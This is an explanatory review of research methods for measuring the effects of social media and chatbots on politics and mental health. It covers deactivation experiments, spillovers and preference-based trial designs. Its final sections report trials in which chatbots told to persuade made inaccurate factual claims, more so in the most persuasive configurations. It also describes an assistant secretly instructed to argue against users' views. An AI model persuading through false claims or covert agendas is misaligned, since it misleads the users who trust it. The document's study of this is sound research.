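Some participants let the team track their phones, which gave better evidence of what replaced the platforms than the self-reports of 2018. Those who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it, but their total time on phone apps fell by only 9 minutes. About three-quarters of the freed time therefore went to other apps. Instagram gained 4 minutes, while Twitter, Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube and web browsers each gained a few. People who left Instagram saved 20 minutes a day there and spent all of it on other apps. (The 2024 paper put the replacement for Facebook at only 26 percent because it counted just social media and news apps.)

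Participants who left Facebook or Instagram did not replace it with news from other sources. The control group reported getting political information an average of 26 times a week, and participants who left either platform reported just over one time fewer. They also named online news outlets and television less often, perhaps because they had been seeing those outlets' stories on Facebook and Instagram.

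The estimand is therefore the difference between using Facebook and spending that time on other things. Using Facebook means about 50 minutes a day of friends, groups and advertisements as well as ranking. People who leave do somewhat more of everything else, and much of that comes through other companies' recommendation algorithms. If TikTok and YouTube polarized people as much as Facebook does, replacing Facebook with them would have no effect on polarization, even though all three had an influence.

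The estimated effect also applies only to people willing to leave for about $25 a week. The sample was more liberal and more engaged in civic life than Facebook users overall, so the team weighted the results to correct for this.

### Why leaving cannot isolate the algorithm

Even a deactivation study with full compliance and no substitutes would leave the effect of ranking unknown. Suppose a score for political hostility averages 62 among Facebook users and 60 among people paid to leave. The table gives three invented situations that would each produce this result.

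| Average hostility score | Ranking has no effect | Ranking explains everything | Ranking's effect is partly offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook with its usual ranking | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| Facebook with a chronological feed | 62 | 60 | 57 |
| No Facebook | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Leaving Facebook lowers hostility by 2 points in every column. But the ranking adds nothing in the first column, 2 points in the second and 5 points in the third, where people would be less hostile with a chronological Facebook than with none. A deactivation study measures only the top and bottom rows. Researchers need the middle row to learn about the ranking, and Meta's experiment with a chronological feed measured it in the same autumn. That experiment found no detectable change in polarization, which is closest to the first column, although its participants were different people.

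A platform can affect its users without ranking what they see. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) studied Facebook's spread to American colleges in 2004 and 2005. Colleges gained access at different times, so the researchers could compare students at colleges that already had Facebook with students at colleges that did not. Allcott and colleagues report that access worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations and that Facebook had no news feed at the time, so a feed algorithm could not have caused the harm.

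WhatsApp allows a similar test today, because content spreads there through personal and group chats rather than recommendations. *Reducing Social Media Usage During Elections* (Majumdar, Ventura and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that limited people's WhatsApp use during elections in several countries. If such an experiment changes people's attitudes, a ranked feed cannot be the reason.

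### Results outside the United States

In *Testing the Effects of Facebook Usage in an Ethnically Polarized Setting* (2021), Ašimović, Nagler and colleagues paid Facebook users in Bosnia and Herzegovina to deactivate their accounts for a week in July 2019, around the annual genocide commemoration. People who left reported lower regard for other ethnic groups than people who stayed, although the researchers had expected the break to improve attitudes. The effect appeared to depend on how ethnically mixed a participant's home area was, which would make sense if Facebook is one of the few places where some people meet members of other groups.

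As in the United States, leaving reduced people's knowledge of the news. The study was small, with 556 participants out of 365,599 people who saw the advertisements, and it covered one week. But it suggests that using less social media does not always reduce hostility.

A much larger test is under way. In *Testing the Causal Impact of Social Media Reduction Around the Globe*, Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues (2025) describe a study of more than 8,000 people in 23 countries, with data collection throughout 2026. Participants cut their social media use for two weeks instead of quitting. The team will measure news knowledge, exposure to online hostility, attitudes between groups and well-being, and will check whether the effects vary with a country's income, inequality and level of democracy. *Nature* reviewed the methods and provisionally accepted the paper before the main data collection, so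 it cannot reject the paper for having uninteresting results. The researchers left the results of their pilots in three countries out of the public version because they want academics and the public to predict the outcome.

The experiment should give a good worldwide average but only a rough picture of any one country. With 8,000 people split evenly into two groups, a simple comparison has a 95 percent confidence interval of about ±0.04 SD. A single country has about 350 people, which widens the interval to about ±0.21 SD. Any analysis of how the effects vary with democracy or inequality will rest on 23 data points, one per country, and countries that differ in democracy also differ in many other ways.

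### One person leaving and everyone leaving

All these experiments remove a few thousand people from platforms that nearly everyone they know still uses. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, argues that the experiments are therefore a poor test of the claim that social media caused much of the decline in American teenagers' mental health since 2012. Critics of the claim often cite the small effects of quitting, but Felton argues that the trials estimate a different quantity from the one the claim is about. Felton takes no position on whether the effects are small or whether the claim is right.

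Part of the difference is time, because the claim concerns teenagers who join social media and use it for years, whereas most trials ask experienced users to stop for a few weeks. In Felton's example, a girl has learned to compare herself with people online, and three weeks away might do little to undo the habit even if social media created it. Similarly, in the X experiment, switching the algorithm on changed political opinions but switching it off did not.

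Felton's main point concerns scale, and simple algebra shows the problem. Consider one person's outcome under three conditions and add and subtract the middle one:

effect of everyone leaving = [outcome if only this person leaves − outcome if nobody leaves] + [outcome if everyone leaves − outcome if only this person leaves]

A deactivation study estimates the average effect of leaving a platform while everyone else stays. It does not measure the spillover, which is the further effect on someone who has already left when everyone else leaves too. Suppose a teenager's anxiety score is 50 if nobody leaves, 49 if only she leaves and 44 if everyone does. The trial would find an improvement of 1 point, but if everyone left, the improvement would be 6 points. The trial's random assignment can be flawless and its estimate correct, because it measures the effect of one person leaving.

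Felton describes several ways in which other people's use could still affect someone who has left:

- Friends show her posts on their own phones.
- Anxiety or low mood that social media causes in her friends spreads to her.
- Her friends organize their social lives online, so she is left out.
- Institutions adapt. If gloomy stories spread better on social media, news outlets publish more of them, and she reads them anyway.

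The same reasoning applies to politics. A person who leaves Facebook still hears what friends learned there and still votes for politicians who write for a Facebook audience. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that many people leaving could change how people get information and what media outlets cover.

*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* goes further, arguing that spillovers make trials systematically underestimate the effects of social media. That is plausible for mood, where most of Felton's examples point that way, but less certain for news knowledge. Individuals who leave Facebook lose the stories that outlets post there. If everyone left, outlets would have a strong reason to reach readers some other way, so the trial would overstate the loss. The size and direction of the second bracket are open questions that evidence on individuals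 cannot settle.

Researchers could measure the second bracket by randomizing whole groups of people who know each other, such as schools or clusters of friends. Technology companies already do this when they test new features. The results are less precise because people in the same school resemble each other, so a hundred students from one school provide less information than a hundred students from a hundred schools. Statisticians describe the loss with the factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people per group and ρ is the share of the variation in the outcome that lies between groups. With 100 students per school and ρ = 0.05, the factor is 5.95, so a trial with 10,000 students would be about as informative as one that randomized 1,700 students individually.

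Felton cites one such trial, reported in an unpublished 2026 paper by Kuipers, Irvani and Mujani, as suggestive evidence that leaving together has larger effects per person than leaving alone. *Survey Reveals Impact of Social Media on Mental Health* (Yaputra, 2026) probably describes the same trial. It reports an experiment that Princeton University ran with the polling firm Irvani directs, covering 1,502 social media users in 30 provincial capitals in Indonesia.

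The trial also shows how hard it is to get a whole group to leave, since only about 33 percent of the other members of participants' groups complied. Dividing by the compliance rate, as Allcott and colleagues did, does not solve the problem here because the offer affects a participant both through her own leaving and through how many of her friends leave, and a single lottery cannot separate the two. Felton notes that researchers in this position can calculate a range for the effect among people who comply, but not a single figure.

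Governments sometimes change access for a whole population, which creates a natural experiment. Indonesia announced that it would start deactivating the accounts of under-16s on 28 March 2026, beginning with eight platforms including YouTube, TikTok, Facebook and Instagram, according to AFP's *Indonesia to ban social media access for under-16s* (2026). Mathai's *Indonesia blocks 4.8 million underage social media accounts* reports that platforms removed or deactivated more than 4.8 million accounts in the first three months.

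Researchers could compare the change in 15-year-olds' mood over that period with the change in 17-year-olds' mood, and attribute the difference to the ban. This difference-in-differences method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. It also assumes that the ban does not affect 17-year-olds, which is doubtful given Felton's argument, because many of them have younger friends and siblings. The ban will not remove everyone it targets, because platforms decide which accounts look underage and children can open new ones.

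The college study by Braghieri, Levy and Makarin is closer to what Felton asks for, because it measures the effect of Facebook's arrival on whole campuses of new users. Its estimate is about 40 percent larger than the 2020 estimate for people who left Facebook. Felton's argument implies such a gap, but the students were also younger, the product was different and the data were sixteen years older, so scale is only one possible reason for it.

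## Experiments that keep the viewer's choice

Deactivation studies estimate effects on people who will leave a platform for a payment. Experiments that assign content have a different problem, because their average effect includes people who would never have chosen that content. An ordinary trial might show a partisan video to a random half of the participants and a neutral one to the rest, then compare their opinions. If the partisan video persuades mainly people who would never have picked it, the measured effect rarely occurs in everyday life. The average can also understate the effect on the people who actually watch such videos, if they are the ones it mainly persuades. Trials that assign people to talk with a chatbot have the same problem when some participants would never have opened one.

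Medical researchers have a similar problem, since a treatment that looks useless on average may work well for the patients who would choose it. According to *Incorporating Preferences Into Treatment Assignment Problems* (2023), Brewin and Bradley proposed in 1989 to randomize only the patients who had no preference and give everyone else the treatment they wanted. But a trial of partisan media designed this way would measure the effect only on people who did not care what they watched.

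### Adding a free-choice group

*Design, Identification, and Sensitivity Analysis for Patient Preference Trials* (Knox, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2018) develops an alternative called the preference-incorporating choice and assignment design, which has five steps.

1. Every participant states which option they would pick.
2. Participants answer unrelated questions, so that their first answer is less likely to influence a later choice.
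3. A lottery divides them into a free-choice group and an assigned group.
4. The free-choice group picks an option and receives it, while a second lottery decides what each person in the assigned group receives.
5. Everyone answers the same questions about their opinions.

These experiments aim to estimate a separate effect for each group of viewers, defined by what they would choose, such as the effect of a partisan show on people who would have picked it. An ordinary trial estimates the average of these effects, weighted by the share of people who would pick each option.

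With only two options, researchers can calculate both effects without using the stated preferences. Suppose 40 percent of people would pick a partisan show and 60 percent a cooking show. The table gives each group's average support for a policy, from 0 to 100, after watching each show.

| Average support (invented) | Would pick the partisan show | Would pick the cooking show |
|---|---|---|
| After the partisan show | 72 | 58 |
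| After the cooking show | 70 | 48 |

The researchers cannot see this table, because they don't know what people in the assigned group would have picked. They can see three averages. People assigned to the partisan show average 63.6 (40 percent of 72 plus 60 percent of 58). People assigned to the cooking show average 56.8. The free-choice group averages 57.6, because the 40 percent who chose the partisan show averaged 72 and the 60 percent who chose the cooking show averaged 48.

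People who prefer cooking watched the same show in the free-choice group and the group assigned to the cooking show, so the 0.8-point difference between these groups comes entirely from the 40 percent who prefer the partisan show. The partisan show's effect on them is 0.8 ÷ 0.4 = 2 points. Similarly, the free-choice group differs from the group assigned to the partisan show only because 60 percent of the free-choice group avoided that show. Its effect on people who would avoid it is (63.6 − 57.6) ÷ 0.6 = 10 points.

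An ordinary trial would estimate the effect at 6.8 points, which is wrong for both kinds of people. A survey of the free-choice group would find a 24-point gap between the two audiences, of which 2 points are the show's effect on its own audience and 22 are self-selection.

The calculation assumes that a show has the same effect whether people choose it or researchers assign it. This assumption could fail if people resent an assigned show and argue with it in their heads.

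The division also makes the estimate less precise, as it does in deactivation studies. Comparing two groups of 20,000 people gives a margin of error of about 0.02 SD. If only 1 percent of people would pick the content, as might be true of extremist videos, the margin for those people is about 2 SD, which is too wide to be useful. The design therefore works best for content with a large audience, but much of the worry about recommendation algorithms is about content that few people would pick.

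### Three options and a stated preference

Studies of partisan media usually need at least three options: one liberal, one conservative and one unrelated to politics. The subtraction no longer works, because some people in the free-choice group picked the liberal option and some the conservative one. The difference between that group and the people assigned to the cooking show combines the effects of both options, so the two effects cannot be separated.

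Among people in the assigned group who said they would pick the conservative option, researchers can compare those who received it with those who received the liberal one. The result is correct if people who say they would pick an option respond, on average, like people who would actually pick it. *Incorporating Preferences Into Treatment Assignment Problems* notes that any answer serves participants equally well when it does not affect what they receive. They therefore have no particular reason to answer carefully. *A LATE-Targeting Experimental Design for Multi-Arm RCTs* (2026), which develops another method for trials with several options, proves that researchers can estimate effects for groups defined by reported preference even if the reports are untrue, but interpreting the method's key assumption in terms of real preferences still requires truthful reports.

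The free-choice group shows how often people choose what they said they wanted. Knox and colleagues tested this in June 2014 with 3,023 American adults, who watched a clip from a liberal news show, a conservative one or an entertainment program. Among Democrats and Republicans in the free-choice group, 91 percent of those who had said they wanted entertainment picked it, compared with 78 percent of those who had said they wanted the other side's news.

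Among people who picked their own side's news, those who had asked for it rated the clip 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1, while those who had asked for entertainment rated it 0.60. Stated preferences therefore differ from real ones by more than noise, and treating the two as equivalent can bias the results.

Without that assumption, researchers can calculate only a range that must contain the true effect. In the 2014 trial, people who said they wanted the other side's news rated it slightly lower than entertainment, a statistically significant difference. But the range for people who would actually have picked it was centered on zero.

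### Fox News, MSNBC or the Food Network

*Persuading the Enemy* (de Benedictis-Kessner, Berinsky and colleagues, 2019) used the design in an online survey of 7,298 Americans. Each participant read one article from Fox News, MSNBC or the Food Network. The two news articles covered the effects of legalizing marijuana and were nearly identical, except that the Fox text opposed legalization and the MSNBC text supported it. The Food Network articles covered grocery shopping.

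In the free-choice group, 41 percent picked Fox, 28 percent MSNBC and 30 percent the Food Network. Republicans mostly picked Fox (61 percent) and Democrats leaned toward MSNBC (45 percent), though 24 percent of Democrats picked Fox. These shares depend heavily on the options offered. When the researchers tried including several entertainment channels, so many people picked entertainment that the study would have needed a much larger sample.

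The team then combined ten drug policy questions into an index from 0 to 1, where 1 is most opposed to legalization. People who preferred and chose Fox scored 0.16 higher (0.72 SD) than people who preferred and chose MSNBC. The assigned group shows how much a single article contributes to such a gap.

| Stated preference | Effect of reading Fox instead of MSNBC (0 to 1 index) |
|---|---|
| Food Network | 0.04 |
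| Fox News | 0.035 |
| MSNBC | 0.018, not significant |

If the people who chose Fox had read the MSNBC article instead, they would have scored about 0.035 lower, which would have narrowed the gap between the two audiences from 0.16 to 0.125. So almost four-fifths of the gap would have existed even if both audiences had read the same article. De Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues also calculate that if each audience had read the other's article, the gap would have fallen to about 0.10.

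The articles moved people who preferred the Food Network at least as much as anyone else. Their estimated score was 0.36 after the Fox article and 0.32 after the MSNBC one, so reading different articles could leave two such people a quarter as far apart as the outlets' own audiences. An ordinary trial would have included this effect in its average, although these people would seldom choose to read such articles. The effect matters for platforms because a feed can show political posts to people who did not look for them.

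These estimates depend on the stated preferences. Between 81 and 84 percent of the free-choice group picked what they had said they would pick. When the team made no assumption about the rest, none of the persuasion effects was statistically distinguishable from zero. For Food Network readers, the confidence interval already includes zero if people who say they prefer entertainment differ in their average opinions from people who would really pick it by only 0.01 on the index. The pattern was largely the same in three further experiments on military strikes against ISIS, fracking and charter schools. This makes chance a less likely explanation but does not remove the problem with stated preferences.

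In *Media Measurement Matters*, Wittenberg, Baum and colleagues (2023) checked stated preferences against behavior by repeating the experiment in February 2018 with 3,513 American adults. The participants came from a panel whose members let a company track their web browsing, so the study could measure most participants' preferences both by what they told the survey and by which news sites they had visited.

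By both measures, people who mostly prefer entertainment can be persuaded by either side. The results differed for people with a taste for partisan news. By stated preference, the other side's outlet seemed able to change their minds. By browsing history, people with one-sided news diets changed little, and mostly in response to their own side's outlet. The first result suggests that exposure to the other side could narrow the divide, whereas the second suggests that partisan news might widen it. Wittenberg and colleagues note that browsing data also have weaknesses, since they miss television and print and rely on a slant score for each website.

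Neither measure shows where a preference came from, and neither do the YouTube subscriptions in Chen and colleagues' data. For example, a person's score might have risen from 0.30 to 0.45 over ten years of watching Fox, and might rise another 0.01 after one more article (these numbers are invented). The experiment estimates the effect of one more article on people as they are now, so its estimate would be 0.01. The earlier rise of 0.15 would look like self-selection, because this person entered the experiment with both the opinion and the preference for Fox.

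### Choosing from slanted recommendations

On a video site, each choice affects the options that come next, so a slanted recommender could have a larger effect than a single slanted article. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. The team, which included four of the researchers behind the earlier design, built a website that looks like YouTube and filled it with real YouTube videos on a single political issue.

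Each participant began with a video that the researchers had assigned. After it ended, the site offered four more, which the team had drawn from YouTube's actual recommendations, and the participant picked one. This continued for up to five videos. A lottery decided which kind of recommendations each person received:

- The balanced version offered two videos from the same side as the one just watched and two from the other side.
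- The slanted version offered three from the same side and one from the other.

Participants had to watch at least 30 seconds of each video before skipping ahead. They answered questions about their opinions a week before the session and again right after it.

The researchers randomly assigned people to slanted or balanced recommendations and then let them choose, so they did not need to know anyone's preferences to estimate the effect. They estimated how slanted recommendations, compared with balanced ones, affect people who are free to pick among them. Hosseinmardi and colleagues could not measure this with the bots they ran on YouTube, because the bots followed fixed rules and had no opinions to change.

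The team recruited 8,883 Americans for four studies. Study 1 dealt with gun control, and the other three dealt with the minimum wage. The first three used the design above, and their final analysis included 6,044 people. The researchers divided participants into liberals, moderates and conservatives based on their earlier answers on the issue. Liberals and conservatives started with a video from their own side, and moderates started with a random one.

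### What people watched and what they believed

The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. The share of chosen videos that were liberal rose by 6 percentage points among liberals and fell by 12 points among conservatives.

These shifts are smaller than "three out of four" suggests, because the slant follows the last video watched. Suppose someone starts with a conservative video and then picks at random from slanted recommendations. The first pick has a 75 percent chance of being conservative. Because picking the one liberal video makes the next set lean liberal, the overall chance falls to 62.5 percent for the second pick, 56 percent for the third and 53 percent for the fourth. The average is about 62 percent, compared with 50 percent under balanced recommendations. This 12-point difference matches the team's benchmark for random choice and amounts to about half a video over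 four picks. The 6-point shift among liberals amounts to about a quarter of a video.

In this setting, participants' own choices added a modest lean toward their side. Whichever version they had, both liberals and conservatives watched a share of videos from their own side that was 4 to 5 percentage points higher than random choice would have produced. In a separate test, people could guess a video's slant from the recommendation page better than chance, but not reliably, and liberal gun-control videos were especially hard to recognize. Some people may have wanted their own side's videos and failed to spot them.

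The effect of slanted recommendations on viewing time varied. In Study 3, moderates who started with a liberal video spent 7.3 minutes longer on the site when recommendations were slanted. In Study 1, moderates who started with a conservative video spent 4.9 minutes less. Both changes are large relative to the average session of 23 minutes.

Opinions moved much less. The team measured them on an index from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and each study could reliably detect an effect of 0.02 to 0.04. Across three studies and four kinds of participant (liberals, conservatives, and moderates with each starting video), two of the twelve comparisons were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, both in Study 3. With slanted recommendations, conservatives ended up 0.03 more conservative, and moderates who had started with a conservative video ended up 0.05 more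 conservative. Liu and colleagues summarize the results as no detectable polarizing effect in the short term. That fairly describes the overall pattern, but both exceptions are in the direction that critics of recommendation algorithms would expect, and Study 3 had the largest sample in the analysis.

The videos themselves could change opinions. With slanted recommendations, moderates who started with a conservative video ended up slightly more conservative than those who started with a liberal one, which shows that the survey could detect persuasion. With balanced recommendations, the starting video made no discernible difference. This pattern fits the idea that a slanted recommender prolongs the influence of whatever someone watches first, although the starting video's effect may not really differ between slanted and balanced recommendations.

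The small change in viewing therefore helps in interpreting the small effects on opinion. The experiment is good evidence that tilting recommendations this much does not transform people's views in one sitting, but it is weaker evidence about a recommender that changes most of what a person watches.

To strengthen the exposure, Study 4 removed viewers' choice and assigned 1,032 participants to fixed sequences of minimum-wage videos. Some sequences became more extreme, to imitate a rabbit hole, and others stayed at the same level. The increasingly extreme sequences had no detectable effect on opinions in any group compared with the constant ones, though seeing liberal rather than conservative videos modestly affected moderates' views. The team built the sequences by hand because the real recommendations they collected did not become more extreme, and extreme videos led, on average, to slightly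 more moderate ones.

### What the site left out

All the videos in a session dealt with the same political issue, so participants could choose a side but could not avoid politics. On YouTube itself, someone who watched a clip about the minimum wage could go back to music. The marijuana experiment included an entertainment option, and the people who preferred it were among the easiest to persuade. Liu and colleagues' averages combine people who prefer entertainment with those who seek out political videos.

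The team avoided white nationalism, videos supporting the Islamic State and vaccine skepticism because showing people such material could harm them, but these are among the subjects that critics worry about most. Opinions on gun control may be too settled to change in half an hour, so the researchers added the minimum wage, which divides the parties less. A person with no previous view on a conspiracy theory might be easier to influence than someone with a long-held view on gun control or the minimum wage.

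The recommendations were also not based on participants' own viewing histories, because the team collected them through YouTube's public software interface (API), which does not personalize results. The set of videos was fixed, so this experiment, like Meta's, could not capture any effect of the algorithm on what people produce.

Although the sessions were short, they were not unusually short for persuasion research. Liu and colleagues reviewed ten years of comparable experiments in *PNAS* and found that the median participant saw the persuasive material for 101 seconds. Many of those experiments changed opinions, so session length alone does not explain the small effects. The study did not measure the effects of months of viewing or whether any effect lasted beyond the final survey. It could also have missed a small group of highly susceptible people. The team had trouble recruiting enough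 participants for sessions this long and doubts that anyone could run a controlled experiment large enough to find much smaller effects.

Liu and colleagues also describe another team's experiment with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users. Nudges increased how much balanced news people watched but had no detectable effect on their attitudes. Participants used the real site over a longer period, which answers some of the objections to a single session on an imitation. But these nudges were toward balance, and nudges toward one side might have a different effect.

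## Assigning people to talk with a persuasive chatbot

In most trials of chatbot persuasion, researchers pick a political topic, tell a chatbot which side to argue, and pay people to take part. They randomly assign some participants to the persuasive conversation and others to something else. Participants have even less choice than visitors to the imitation YouTube site, who could pick their next video.

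### Arguments about policy

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) report the largest of these trials in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which describes three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with statements about a political issue from 0 to 100, exchanged two to ten rounds of messages with a language model, and rated the statements again. The experiments covered 707 issues and 19 models, and the researchers told each model which position to argue for. The control group had no persuasive conversation.

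On average, the conversations moved opinions 9.4 points toward the model's side, and 15.2 points among people who had disagreed at the start. Some participants instead read a 200-word argument written by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5. Talking with these models moved people 41 and 52 percent more, respectively, than reading did. Reading moved opinions about 7 points, and conversation added about 3. A good leaflet might achieve much of what the chatbot did, if people read it.

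The team also randomized features of the chatbot. Its effect was 8.3 points when it was told simply to be persuasive and 10.6 when it was told to supply facts and evidence. The effects of two GPT-4o versions of about the same size, which OpenAI had refined differently after initial training, differed by 3.5 points. Tailoring arguments to the individual, a common fear, added only about 0.4 points.

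More persuasive chatbots tended to be less accurate. The researchers checked the models' factual claims and estimated the results for the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training.

| | Average chatbot tested | Most persuasive combination |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion, everyone | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Change in opinion, people who disagreed at first | 15.2 points | 26.5 points |
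| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |

That is about one inaccurate claim in an average conversation and between six and seven in the most persuasive kind. It is unclear whether the false claims made the conversations more persuasive. Telling one model to make information up did not make it more persuasive, but the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test was weak.

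Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues think the number of claims drives persuasion, because the instructions that produced more claims also changed more minds. But they randomly assigned the instructions rather than the number of claims, and an instruction to supply facts may also change a model's tone, length or apparent confidence. Comparing individual conversations would be even less reliable, because the person and the chatbot produce a conversation together, as Fresh and Shin (2026) explain in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* In their example, researchers assign a therapist and an internet troll to the same rude chatbot. The therapist calms the exchange and the troll escalates it, so comparing rude and civil conversations partly means comparing trolls and therapists. Similarly, curious people may draw more facts out of a chatbot and also be more willing to change their minds.

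### Arguments about candidates

Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues ran similar trials about elections, and *Nature* published them at the same time. Two months before the 2024 US presidential election, they randomly assigned 2,306 Americans to talk with a chatbot that promoted either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them.

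Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward Trump. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, note that a trial on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs also found effects of 10 points or more. Americans may have had more settled opinions about Trump and Harris than about the ballot measure.

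The chatbots became much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts. Most of their claims were accurate, but chatbots that promoted right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, even though the researchers had told them to stick to facts.

### Chatbots against debaters and canvassers

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared newer models with skilled human persuaders. Their four experiments ran between October 2025 and May 2026 and included 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 text conversations. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The control group chatted with ChatGPT about a nonpolitical topic, which removes any effect of chatting itself.

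| Persuader | Change in agreement, compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, had three weeks to prepare and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they practiced against the AI that had beaten them and looked up what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations.

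The AI's advantage came from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to messages and delays of human length, it did no better than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with a 95 percent interval from −1.7 to 1.6). This is stronger evidence about quantity than the 2025 correlations, because participants were randomly assigned to the slower AI. It also suggests that the advantage might shrink in spoken conversation.

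In the last experiment, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children tried to persuade people to donate part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects faded. The team contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the policy conversations, and 2,782 people answered. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. Earlier studies followed up sooner and found that more of the effect remained. In the 2025 UK trials, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect was left after a month, and Lin and colleagues found about a third. Chen, Kalla and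 colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, found a little over half after five weeks.

Participants were also poor at spotting false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

### The effect of an arranged conversation

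All of these trials estimate the effect of a conversation that researchers arranged on a topic they chose, among people who had signed up for paid surveys. Chen, Kalla and colleagues divide persuasion into receiving a message and then accepting it. Trials ensure that people receive the message and measure whether they accept it.

In an invented example, a chatbot moves people 10 points but only 2 in 100 voters would ever talk with it, while an advertisement moves people 1 point and reaches 60 in 100. If those 2 voters respond as trial participants do, the chatbot moves the average voter 0.2 points and the advertisement 0.6. Chen, Kalla and colleagues made a more careful estimate that included the cost of getting people's attention. They estimated that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and about $100 with ordinary campaigning, but concluded that campaigns could expand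 the ordinary methods much more easily.

### Who would start one

Many people already bring politics to chatbots. About half of American adults say they use chatbots, and about 42 percent of those users say they search for information with them, according to a Pew Research Center survey cited in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,499 people in the UK for *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*. They found that as many as 32 percent of chatbot users, or 13 percent of eligible voters, had used a chatbot in the week before the 2024 general election to look for political information relevant to their vote.

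Few of these exchanges resemble the trials, because people mostly ask for help rather than a debate. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that information seeking, writing and document processing made up 89.5 percent of users' political messages in its sample. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla cite Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with its chatbot Claude in one week of September 2026. About 0.51 percent concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 percent asked for a voting recommendation.

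The British survey counts people and the American logs count conversations, so their results can differ without contradicting each other. If a third of users ask one election question in a week and every user has 50 conversations that week, elections make up about 0.7 percent of all conversations. Many people can therefore use chatbots for politics even if political conversations are a tiny share of the total.

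Velez and colleagues measured how much it matters that researchers arrange the conversation. One openly persuasive chat about universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, shifted people's views by 0.36 standard deviations. That was about ten times the effect of eight weeks with an assistant secretly instructed to argue against people's views on the policy when the subject came up naturally.

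People who start political conversations with chatbots may also respond differently from people who don't. Velez and colleagues expect them to be politically engaged, with opinions that are hard to change. But someone who asks a chatbot how to vote may be undecided, and so easier to persuade than the average participant. A free-choice group like the one Knox and colleagues used with television clips could help settle this, but none of the trials described here had one.

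Campaigns can also start the conversation themselves. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes campaigns that experimented with AI text messages before the midterm elections, sometimes to persuade voters. Voters then only have to reply, so the reply rate measures take-up. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) finds no evidence of AI persuasion in the real world and argues that the strong trial results have not carried over. The lack of evidence counts against a large effect, but without a comparison group nobody would notice a shift of a fraction of a point.

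### Who would stay

Participants in the 2025 UK trials received a fixed fee and could leave after two rounds of messages, yet their conversations averaged seven rounds and nine minutes. Payment alone doesn't explain this, and the researchers reasonably take it as a sign of interest. But people who take paid surveys have already set the time aside, while someone using a chatbot outside a study can close the chat and do something else.

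Other trials make it harder to quit early. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) required at least three exchanges with the chatbot. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) kept people on the chatbot's page for at least 30 seconds and moved them on after 500 seconds.

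Dropping out of the survey altogether is a separate problem. In the 2025 UK trials, between 1.7 and 3.5 percent of participants left after random assignment without giving a final opinion. In the 2026 trials the figure was 3.5 to 5 percent, and in two of the four experiments people in the AI and control groups left less often than people matched with human persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues recalculated the results under pessimistic assumptions about the missing people, and the AI kept its advantage. This supports the comparison within the trial, but it doesn't show how many people would abandon the same conversation if they weren't paid.

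### What the conversation would replace

As with quitting Facebook, the effect of talking with a chatbot depends on the alternative. Tappin points out in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that even the direction of the effect can change. Someone who skips a campaign's chatbot might see the campaign's advertisement instead, or hear nothing from the campaign.

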